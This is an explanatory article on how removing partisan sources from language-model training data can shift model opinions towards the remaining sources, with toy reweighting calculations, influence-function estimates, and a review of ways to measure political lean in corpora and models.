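# Substitution effects when filtering ideological content from language model training data

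## What does it mean to filter a viewpoint out of training data?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now often contains trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Developers remove spam, duplicates and pornography from the text they collect, and often pages that another program has scored as hateful or badly written. Some of the removed text expresses a political outlook or reflects the habits of a subculture, and a developer might also remove a source specifically because it does.

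Removing a partisan source from a model's training data does not necessarily make the model more neutral. The model will still answer political questions, drawing on the remaining text, which has leanings of its own. If its answers shift towards the remaining sources, that is a substitution effect.

Direct tests of substitution are scarce, and nobody appears to have published one that trains two models on corpora differing only by one political outlet or forum and then compares their opinions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the opinions in several corpora correlate strongly with those of the models trained on them, but they present this as an association and leave changing the data to future work. Other experiments filter out different content, such as discussion of AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).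 Much of the case for substitution is therefore inferred from related experiments.

### How a corpus comes together

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training recipes, which most companies keep secret, so its Olmo 3 models make a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots. A blocklist of web addresses, a language detector and crude rules about length, symbols and repetition cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. In the final mix, web pages supplied 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs about 14% and code about 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04%.

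That recipe doesn't list news and forums separately because they are part of the web crawl. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to label a cleaned sample of Common Crawl by topic and format. By format, the sample was 22.9% personal blogs, 9.0% news articles, and 8.3% comment sections and discussion forums. By topic, 7.9% of it was politics.

Older corpora combined named collections such as Wikipedia, Reddit and sets of books, so anyone who wanted to exclude Reddit could leave out one collection. Excluding a source from a web crawl requires finding it among millions of sites. Wettig and colleagues counted about 14.7 million site names in their sample, of which only about 18,500 had contributed more than a thousand documents each.

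### The stages of training

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. For Olmo 3, building the base model took over 90% of the computing power. Its developers ended this phase with more next-token training on smaller sets of selected text, a step they call midtraining.

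Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a chosen set of documents. It costs far less than training a new model, which makes it attractive for experiments. Adding partisan articles at this stage is easy, but removing the influence of a source in the original corpus is hard because the model has already been trained on it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and often on tasks with a reward for success. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this stage removes all the effects of the pretraining corpus. Reward models score answers during post-training, and developers build them from base models. The study found that reward models built from two families of base model still differed in the values they favoured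 after training on the same preference data. More preference data narrowed the difference, but a substantial one remained even with very large amounts. The study measured only two dimensions of value, neither of them party-political.

### Four ways to remove text, and a milder one

On a hypothetical forum called Fencepost, ranchers and homesteaders argue that the federal government should hand its public land to the states. Three posts, used here as test cases, all support this policy. The first is a rant about the federal land agency, full of swearing. The second is a polite 2,000-word essay with tables of grazing fees. The third is a one-line joke in forum slang, without profanity.

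The least precise method is a web-address blocklist. Blocking Fencepost removes all three posts, along with every thread about mending a water pump, but leaves the copy of the essay that a local newspaper reprinted. A blocklist can include any site, but in practice developers use them for purposes other than filtering viewpoints. *CuraWeb* (2026) used one to block spam and adult sites, which kept 94.5% of the documents screened, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes one for malicious sites.

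A word-list filter checks a page's text instead of its address. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every page that contained any entry from a public list of obscene words. Such a rule deletes the rant and keeps the joke and the essay, unless the essay is on the same page as the rant. Because the rule doesn't account for context, it also deletes a page where a Fencepost opponent quotes the rant to condemn it. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found one listed insult throughout a set of historical newspapers, where it always referred to female dogs or other animals.

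Toxicity classifiers are meant to do better. They score a text for rude, hateful or abusive language, and the developer discards whatever scores above a threshold. Google's Perspective API, the best-known example, returns a number between 0 and 1, which can be read roughly as the share of people who would call the message toxic. The rant would score high and the essay low. The joke could score high or low, depending on whether the classifier's training data contained that kind of slang. But the essay might also score higher than expected. When Arnett and colleagues ran an existing classifier on old books and newspapers, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and was sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

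Quality classifiers score a text by its similarity to a reference set that somebody has judged good, or by its educational value. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to predict the ratings, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. This cut the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Fencepost's essay might well pass such a filter, but the rant and the joke almost certainly would not.

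Changing the reference set can reverse the result. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to rate short texts as higher quality because its reference texts were shorter than the web pages it compared them with. That classifier could score the joke above the essay.

Real pipelines combine several of these tools. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), gives the usual order as quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering. Strictness can also vary by type of page. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes quality thresholds for general English and science pages but no classifier for mathematics.

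The milder option is downweighting, where the developer keeps the source but shows the model less of it, say one Fencepost post in ten. Olmo 3's developers could do this. They sorted their web pages into 24 topics, one of them politics, and 20 grades of quality within each topic, then set how often to sample from each of the 480 resulting bins. They mostly describe the reverse, upsampling. One illustrative setting drops the worst 40% of a topic and repeats the best 5% seven times. But a training run has a fixed number of tokens, so repeating some pages means showing fewer of the others.

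A developer who removes text outright but wants to keep the corpus the same size must add other text, called the backfill. Replacing Fencepost with encyclopedia articles is a different change from replacing it with more forum posts.

### Why a filter for tone can change the politics

Suppose ranchers and conservationists have each written 1,000 posts about grazing, and a filter removes every post above a toxicity threshold, 300 by ranchers and 100 by conservationists. That leaves 700 posts by ranchers and 900 by conservationists, so the ranchers' share falls from 50% to about 44%, even if every removed post was abusive. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) make the general point in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* that even a perfect measure of toxicity would not prevent this distortion unless toxicity were unrelated to topic. The two were related in their collection of five million political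 tweets, where deleting the toxic tweets changed the mix of topics but deleting the same number at random did not.

Quality filters also change the mix of content in a corpus. Wettig and colleagues compared their web sample with what two popular filters would select from it. One was FineWeb's educational filter, and the other favours text resembling a reference set made up mostly of chatbot conversations.

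| Share of the corpus | Before filtering | Educational filter | Chatbot-likeness filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Politics (as a topic) | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |

Both filters are called quality filters, but one roughly halves the share of forum discussion and the other raises it by half. If ranchers argue mostly on forums and conservationists mostly in reports and magazines, the choice of filter also affects whose arguments appear more often in the training data.

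That last step is an inference, because the table counts topics and formats, not viewpoints. Habibi and colleagues point out that if each political side wrote half of the text on every topic, deleting one side entirely would leave the topic shares unchanged. Penedo and colleagues came a little closer to measuring outlook by testing how well their models predicted text from different parts of the internet. The model trained on the educational selection was generally worse than its counterpart at predicting text from Gab (a social network popular with the far right), 4chan and the anti-feminist "manosphere", and better at predicting Wikipedia and academic writing. The rating instructions specified grade-school and middle-school knowledge and did not mention those communities. However, the comparison did not test opinions, and a model that is worse at predicting a community's text does not necessarily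 express less agreement with it.

### What could happen to the model's opinions

A model has opinions only in a limited sense. Its stance on a specific policy is the support or opposition its answers show, and its political lean is the overall direction of many stances, usually on a left-right scale. A substitution effect is a shift in a model's opinions towards those of the remaining sources after developers remove or downweight one source. Neighbouring sources, which cover the same questions as that source in similar language or from a similar outlook, are the most likely to gain influence.

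When a model trained on a corpus without Fencepost is asked whether Washington should hand over its land, four outcomes are possible. The same removal could produce different outcomes on different questions.

After a viewpoint is filtered out, the model's answers on the topic may become vague, or switch between yes and no as the wording of the question changes. Ceron and colleagues score stances from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support, so a model that gives inconsistent answers scores near 0. That score looks like neutrality, but it may only mean that the model lacks the arguments.

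After filtering, the model may shift towards neighbouring sources, which is substitution in the strict sense. The direction of the shift is hard to predict because sources can be neighbours in different ways. A libertarian magazine shares Fencepost's conclusion but bases it on property rights rather than life on a ranch. A conservationists' forum shares the subject and the chatty style, but its members favour the opposite policy. A shift towards the magazine would leave the model's answer on public land unchanged but might change its answers on farm subsidies.

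Removing a single forum from a crawl of millions of sites may well have little effect on the model, because the same views appear elsewhere, such as in reprinted essays, talk radio transcripts, and senators' speeches.

Or it may move in a direction nobody predicted. Perhaps the conservationists quote ranchers only to mock them, and once Fencepost is removed, those quotations are most of what remains of the ranchers' case. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports a mixed result from a real corpus, though for social bias rather than politics. When Reddit was removed from the training data, gender bias scores moved closer to neutral on both tests, but racial bias scores moved in opposite directions. The same study found that changing only the random seed of a training run can alter bias scores unpredictably, so a difference between one model trained with a source and one trained without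 it may be partly due to chance.

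## Why would removing one source strengthen others?

During pretraining, a model predicts best when its probabilities match how often each continuation appears in similar passages. Suppose 100 passages in a corpus end with a verdict on whether the federal government should hand its land to the states, and 60 of them favour the transfer. A model that learned only from those passages would do best by giving the favourable verdict a probability of 60%. If a developer deletes 30 of the favourable passages, 30 of the remaining 70 are in favour, and the best prediction drops to about 43%. The existing arguments against the transfer now make up a larger share of the text, even though their number hasn't changed.

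The same arithmetic works for any number of sources. Let w_i stand for the share of the text that source i supplies. All the shares sum to 1, so removing source A leaves a total of 1 − w_A, and every other source's share rises from w_i to

w_i / (1 − w_A)

Removing a source with a 30% share makes each of the other shares about 1.43 times as large.

A model's opinion on a question depends on each source's share of the relevant text, which can be very different from its share of the corpus. A corpus of a trillion tokens might contain only 10 million tokens about public land transfers, 3 million of them from Fencepost, the hypothetical ranchers' forum. Those posts are only 0.0003% of the corpus, so deleting them barely changes any other source's share of it, but they are 30% of the text on this policy. If the forum has no text on abortion or trade, removing it wouldn't change the shares on those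 questions.

### A toy model with four sources

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on which remaining sources gain the removed source's influence. In this example, a language model's stance is the average stance of the relevant text, weighted by each source's share. Stances are on Ceron and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1.

| Source | Share of relevant text | Stance | Share × stance |
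|---|---|---|---|
| A: Fencepost | 30% | +0.8 | +0.24 |
| B: libertarian magazine | 40% | +0.3 | +0.12 |
| C: conservationists' forum | 15% | −0.6 | −0.09 |
| D: regional newspapers | 15% | −0.2 | −0.03 |

The last column adds up to an average of 0.24, which is mild support for the transfer. The table below shows how that average changes under different assumptions about Fencepost's 30%.

| Scenario | A | B | C | D | Average stance |
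|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 30% | 40% | 15% | 15% | +0.24 |
| A removed, its share spread in proportion | 0% | 57% | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| A removed, its share all goes to B | 0% | 70% | 15% | 15% | +0.09 |
| A removed, its share all goes to C | 0% | 40% | 45% | 15% | −0.18 |
| Only 12% of A's text removed, the gap spread in proportion | 27% | 41% | 16% | 16% | +0.22 |

In the proportional case, the average falls to exactly 0 because the magazine's support cancels out the opposition from the other two sources. Slightly different shares would give a nonzero average. A developer might mistake the 0 for neutrality, even though none of the remaining sources is neutral.

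The size of the proportional shift follows from the reweighting formula. If m is the average before removal and s_A is the removed source's stance, the average changes by

−(w_A / (1 − w_A)) × (s_A − m)

Here the average changes by −(0.3 / 0.7) × 0.56, or −0.24. The average moves away from the removed source's stance, and it moves further if the source was larger or its stance was further from the average. Removing a source whose stance equals the average leaves the average unchanged, however large the source is.

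The last row of the table describes a leaky filter. If it catches only 12% of Fencepost's text on the policy, a low but not unrealistic rate, the average barely changes. The developer would then see almost no substitution, because the filter removed so little.

### Does the lost influence spread evenly?

The proportional case assumes what choice theory, the study of how people pick among options, calls the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this assumption, removing or adding other options does not affect the relative probability of choosing either of two options, according to ATAP, the Australian government's guidance on transport planning. Rodríguez, in lecture notes on statistical models of choice, traces the assumption to work by Luce in 1959. In the toy model, the magazine supplied 40% of the text and the conservationists' forum 15%, a ratio of 8 to 3. The proportional case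 keeps that ratio after Fencepost is removed.

In the standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus that differs only in its paint. Drivers outnumber blue-bus riders two to one. If the red bus stops running, the assumption requires that ratio to stay the same, so two-thirds of commuters would drive and one-third would take the blue bus. Most of the red bus's riders would have switched to cars even though an equivalent bus was still available. It is far more likely that they would all take the blue bus, leaving the town split evenly between cars and buses. Betancourt (2026) works through this case in *Discrete Choice Modeling* and concludes that models with this property perform poorly when some options are better substitutes for each other than the rest are. The economist Daniel McFadden had already called this a "sometimes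 undesirable property" in a survey of choice models, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976).

A neighbouring source could gain influence as the blue bus gains riders. This is only an analogy, since a model doesn't choose between training sources, but there is a plausible mechanism. A question phrased the way ranchers talk resembles Fencepost's posts more than it resembles a newspaper report. Without those posts, the most similar remaining text may have the most influence on the answer. If that text is in the libertarian magazine, the average falls only to 0.09. If half of Fencepost's share goes to the magazine and the other half spreads in proportion, the average is 0.045.

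But the conservationists' forum also resembles Fencepost in subject and style. If the model generalises mainly by those similarities, Fencepost's influence could go to its opponents on the forum, and the average would fall to −0.18. So even in the toy model, whether the remaining stance is for or against the policy depends on which kinds of similarity matter inside the network.

The assumption can fail when training text is removed, because the removal changes the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. Betancourt shows that the assumption holds whenever fixed scores pass through softmax, the function language models use to convert scores into probabilities. If someone blocks one token in a finished model, for example, its probability spreads over the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities.

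Betancourt also points out that nobody can infer a substitution pattern from choices made from a single set of options. To learn whether the red bus's riders would take the blue bus, an analyst needs data from days when one of the buses wasn't running. Similarly, researchers can't learn from one finished model's opinions which sources would gain influence after a removal. They need models trained on different versions of the corpus, or a reliable way to estimate what such models would do.

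### What backfill changes

The choice of backfill also affects which sources gain influence. If a developer draws it at random from the rest of the corpus, the magazine, the conservationists' forum and the newspapers stay in roughly the same proportions to one another, as in the proportional case. At least one filtering experiment has used random backfill. A developer who instead fills the gap with back issues of the magazine produces, intentionally or not, the case in the third row of the table.

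However, random backfill does not restore the amount of relevant text. In the trillion-token example, removing Fencepost's posts on the policy leaves 7 million relevant tokens. Replacing the 3 million deleted tokens with random text adds only about 21 relevant tokens, or roughly a sentence, because almost all of the random text is about other subjects.

The amount of text could matter because a model with little text on a question may fall back on a general default. Suppose this default is neutral and has the same weight as 2 million tokens of relevant text. With 10 million tokens at an average stance of 0.24, the model's stance would be 0.24 × 10/12, or 0.20. Now suppose a filter removes 80% of each of the four sources' text on the policy. The average stance of the remaining text is still 0.24, but the model's stance falls to 0.24 × 2/4, or 0.12. The model's stance is still favorable but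 weaker, and each source's share of the text is unchanged.

This makes it harder to recognise substitution from a single score. A drop from 0.20 to 0.12 could mean that opponents have gained influence or that the model has less text to learn from. The reasons the model gives might help distinguish the two. If it has started to use the conservationists' arguments, substitution is the better explanation, whereas vaguer answers suggest a shortage of text.

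### Estimating a removal without retraining

The most direct way to find out what a source contributes is to retrain the model without it, but retraining a modern language model takes a great deal of compute. Influence functions, which require less compute, estimate from a single trained model how its behaviour would have differed without a particular training example.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, describe the calculation in two steps. The user first picks a quantity to track, f, such as the model's loss (its prediction error) on a sentence that supports the land transfer. In a training set of N examples, each example has a weight of 1/N, so removing one is the same as lowering its weight by 1/N. The first step estimates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would shift if that weight changed. The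 second estimates how f would respond to the shift. Both steps treat a curve as a straight line, which works well when the change is small. For a group of examples, the result is

change in f ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · (sum of g_i over the group)

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i, which describes how that loss changes as each parameter changes. H describes the curvature of the training loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, and ∇f is the gradient of f. The formula treats a group's effect as the sum of its members' individual effects.

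That is a problem for studying the removal of a whole forum. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) notes that the approximation suits small changes, while removing a group is a large one. In the four-source example, a straight-line estimate of the effect of removing Fencepost is −0.3 × 0.56, or about −0.17, which would leave the average at 0.07. The true average in the proportional case is 0. The estimate understates the effect because it ignores the shrinking total. Each deleted post increases the share of every remaining post, including the rest of Fencepost's, so the next deletion has a bigger effect. For the same reason, removing either half of Fencepost alone lowers the average by about 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.24.

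When examples overlap, their individual effects also may not add up to their combined effect. If the training data includes both Fencepost's essay on grazing fees and the local newspaper's reprint of it, deleting either copy might have little effect on what the model learns because the other is still there, while deleting both might have a large effect. When text is added instead, two near-copies can each look valuable, but the second contributes little once the model has the first, so summing their effects overstates the benefit by counting it twice.

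### Accounting for overlap

Heo and colleagues add a term for every pair of examples in the group:

(1 / 2N²) × (sum of κ(i, j) over all pairs i and j)

κ(i, j) measures how far the parameter shifts associated with examples i and j point in the same direction, giving more weight to directions in which f curves sharply. In the simplest case, κ is positive when two examples push the model in similar directions, near zero when their effects are unrelated and negative when they push in opposite directions. If f is a loss, a positive term means that removing the examples together raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so the correction matters most for large groups of similar examples, such as posts from a forum whose members repeat the same arguments.

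Heo and colleagues proved that, for classifiers, the sign of κ depends on the labels. Two similar inputs with the same label largely repeat each other, but if their labels differ, they complement each other because together they show the model where the boundary between the labels lies. By analogy, two ranchers' posts in favour of the transfer would overlap, but a rancher's post and a conservationist's reply about the same grazing permit might teach the model more together than separately. Nobody seems to have checked whether this holds for political text.

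The first test of the method used six combinations of a dataset and a small model, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and predicting the strength of concrete. For each combination, the researchers built 50 groups of similar training examples, usually 400 each. They removed each group, retrained the model from scratch and compared the actual effects with the estimates. The standard sum was close to useless on some of the harder tasks. The new method ranked the groups more accurately in all six cases, with a rank correlation up to 0.67 higher.

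They also used the method to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. It selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 example instructions and answers for each of seven tasks. Models trained on those selections averaged 66.9 across the tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selections and 57.3 for selections based on the standard sum. On school mathematics problems, the model trained on the standard sum's selections scored 19.4, compared with 46.8 for random selections, probably because the sum favored many examples that each looked useful but taught the same thing. This experiment is closer to filtering a pretraining corpus than the tests on small classifiers are, but it added instructions during post-training, while filtering removes text from pretraining. None of the tests used political text.

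The method also corrects only the second step, the response of f, and still estimates the parameter shift with a straight line. In the four-source example, the quantity of interest is the average itself, so the pairwise term would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.07. An earlier correction by other researchers addresses the parameter shift, but it was unstable in Heo and colleagues' tests.

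Even an accurate total can be misleading. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that an estimate near zero can mean either that a group's members all have weak effects or that their strong effects cancel out. Suppose Fencepost's angry threads push a model towards the transfer and its calmer threads push it away. The estimate for the whole forum might be close to zero, and a developer might conclude that filtering it is harmless. But a toxicity filter would delete mainly the angry threads, and the model would shift away from the transfer.

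Choi and colleagues found that the standard estimate, which sums the effects of a group's members, tends to be less accurate when those effects vary more. They propose dividing the group into clusters and adjusting each cluster's contribution separately. On an image-classification task with 30% of the training data removed, rescaling the whole group's estimate by a single factor improved on the standard estimate. Adjusting two clusters separately then raised the share of variation that the estimates explained from 89.1% to 94.5%. However, they measured accuracy against a mathematical stand-in for retraining, not against retrained models.

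### Where real networks depart from averaging

Retraining experiments on grammar and facts provide the best evidence on how far the averaging model holds for language models. For *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They compared models trained on a full corpus with models trained on the same corpus without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported particular facts.

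Removing grammatical patterns often had a large effect. On a test of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context ("I'm not playing anymore"), accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Facts were much harder to remove. The researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for models trained on a collection of openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for models trained on Wikipedia.

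Part of the explanation may be that models learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues used influence functions to find the ten sentences that mattered most for each fact in the Wikipedia model. Of these sentences, 66% mentioned only one half of the fact and 19% mentioned both halves. Similarly, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn the grammar of "the boy hurt himself". If models learn opinions in a similar way, the text relevant to a policy has no clear boundary. A model that never saw a post about land transfers might still infer what ranchers think of them from ranchers' complaints about fences and water rights. The averaging model leaves such text out, so it may overstate the effect of removing a source.

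These rankings are uncertain. Influence functions assume that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would lower the loss, and developers rarely train neural networks that far. The actual effect of removing one example can also depend on the randomness of the training run. The method found relevant text more often than not, but it would be risky to blame a particular forum for a model's opinion based on an influence score alone.

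The small drop in factual accuracy is also the net result of larger gains and losses. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after filtering, but a drop of 3.2 points on 3,221 facts is a net loss of only about 100, so it must have gained roughly 160 facts that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to interference between questions. With "Warsaw" removed, for example, the model may stop giving it as the capital of other countries and correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. They trained only one model on each version of the corpus, so chance may account for some of the gains and losses.

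The toy model leaves out this interference because it treats each question separately. In a real model, removing Fencepost might change an answer about national parks or farm subsidies, where phrases learned from the forum had been competing with other answers. Researchers who test only the policy the removed source discussed would miss these effects.

Another difference is that a model usually has to give one answer rather than an average. Suppose a model always gives the more probable verdict. In the example with 100 passages, it would favour the transfer every time, because the favourable verdict has a probability of 60%. Deleting 10 favourable passages lowers that to 56%, which doesn't change the answer. Deleting 30 lowers it to 43%, and the model now opposes the transfer every time. A gradual change in the training text can therefore have no visible effect at first and then reverse the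 answer.

Finally, the toy model pools all the relevant text, while a real model adapts to the wording of the question. After Fencepost's removal, a real model might draw mostly on the libertarian magazine when a question is written like a policy memo, and on the conservationists when the same question is written in forum slang. It could then lean slightly towards the transfer in one style and against it in the other.

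## How political are training corpora, and do models follow them?

To detect a substitution effect, researchers have to measure the opinions in both a model's training text and its answers. Both are hard to measure. Some popular tests of a model's opinions are so sensitive to wording that rephrasing a question can change the result more than a filter probably would.

### Political questionnaires

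Many studies have given language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire from 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, each scored from −10 to 10.

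*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found models in all four quadrants of this compass before any post-training. BERT models were generally more authoritarian than GPT models. The paper tentatively attributes this to training text, since early corpora drew heavily on books, while later ones consist mostly of web pages, which tend to be more liberal. But model families differ in more than their corpora, and the study also found that models of different sizes within the same family differed in political lean.

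Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how far language models' results on the Political Compass Test depend on the way researchers ask. Of the 12 earlier studies they found that gave models the test, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, five of their ten models gave at most one valid answer to the 62 propositions, and even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) similarly objects that a forced choice records a preference even where a real user would have received a refusal.

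Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the results. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Across ten paraphrases of the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions.

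A filter's effect could easily be smaller than that, because reversing a model's opinion on one policy might barely change its compass score. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the test's secret scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Going from one extreme answer to the other on a single proposition moves either the economic score by 1.11 points on average or the social score by 0.47. The change of wording therefore moved GPT-3.5's social score about as much as completely reversing five answers would.

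Scores near the centre are also ambiguous. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average. But under this design, a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option averages out to the exact centre. The smallest models scored near the centre, and the researchers warn against reading this as moderation.

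Averages seem more stable than single answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on parliamentary motions and then rephrased the prompt. Smaller models sometimes switched their vote, but the overall ideological pattern held. But a study of substitution also needs reliable answers on particular policies, since a source may influence only a few of them.

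### Repeated questions and open answers

One remedy is to ask the same thing many times in different ways. Ceron and colleagues use 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. Each statement has six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combine each version with 12 different instructions and sample 30 answers to every prompt, which gives 2,160 answers per statement and more than half a million per model.

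The negated and inverted versions help expose a model that agrees with everything, because its answers contradict each other and its score moves towards 0. Each statement also belongs to one or more of eight policies. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as support for an expanded welfare state.

Another remedy is to let the model write freely and have people or a second model judge the result. Röttger and colleagues asked two models for texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces, and had GPT-4 classify each one as agreeing with the proposition, disagreeing or neither. On 200 answers that people had also labelled, GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time. On roughly one proposition in three, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in free text, and no proposition showed the reverse. Most changes on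 economic questions were from left to right, so the format affected the models' apparent lean.

Such a bias matters less in a comparison before and after filtering if it is the same in both models. A half-point shift in both would cancel out, but the bias would differ between them if filtering also changed how the model responds to a format, for instance by making it refuse more often.

AI companies have developed their own tests, which are closer to everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay against it. A grader model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality, whether they mention opposing views and whether the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Claude Opus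 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader scores the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage, opinions presented as the model's own, and language that amplifies the user's slant. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models. Charged liberal questions reduced the answers' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

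These tests would detect substitution poorly. They measure how an assistant handles political requests, and companies deliberately shape that behavior in post-training. A model could write equally good essays for and against the transfer of federal land even after its underlying stance had reversed. Another weakness is that the grader is itself a language model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human graders, but two models that missed the same problems would also agree.

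### Left- and right-leaning text in the corpora

Ceron and colleagues measured the text itself, using the corpora of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which are public and mostly separate. They randomly sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left- or right-leaning, the document received the political label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the researchers used Gemma's label.

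| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
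| Better and worse answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents are more common in all six datasets, but few documents have a political label. The average share with one is 5.4% in the four pretraining and midtraining datasets and 2.46% in the two post-training datasets.

The labels contain errors. On 2,923 American news articles that people had classified, the two models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from a training corpus, they identified 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Since they missed a larger share of the left-leaning text in both tests, the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

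Errors on neutral pages are harder to assess. The classifier labelled about 6% of the Dolma 3 sample as political. If it mislabelled just 2% of the neutral pages as political, those errors would make up about a third of the pages with that label. The test on corpus documents didn't include neutral ones, so it can't rule this out.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance using the web addresses of well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from these outlets, depending on the corpus. This support is weaker than it appears because the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so taking the same number of articles from each would already give 79%. The check also covered only documents that the classifier had labelled left or right, so it isn't fully independent of the classifier.

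Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both discuss the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Left-leaning documents also concentrate on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Removing many right-leaning documents would therefore change the balance much more on some questions than on others.

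### From lean to stance

Because the eight policies are more specific than a left-right label, Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, decide whether each document supports or opposes each policy. If S documents support a policy and O documents oppose it, the corpus's stance is

(S − O) / (S + O)

In the sample from the Pile, 1,061 documents support expanded environmental protection and 313 oppose it. The difference divided by the total (748/1,374) gives a score of 0.54. For restrictive migration policy, 459 documents support it and 533 oppose it, which gives a score of −0.07.

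The formula doesn't account for the amount of text. A corpus with 30 documents in favour and 10 against gets the same score as one with 30,000 in favour and 10,000 against. The formula also gives a short forum post the same weight as a long report, although the model trains on far more tokens from the report.

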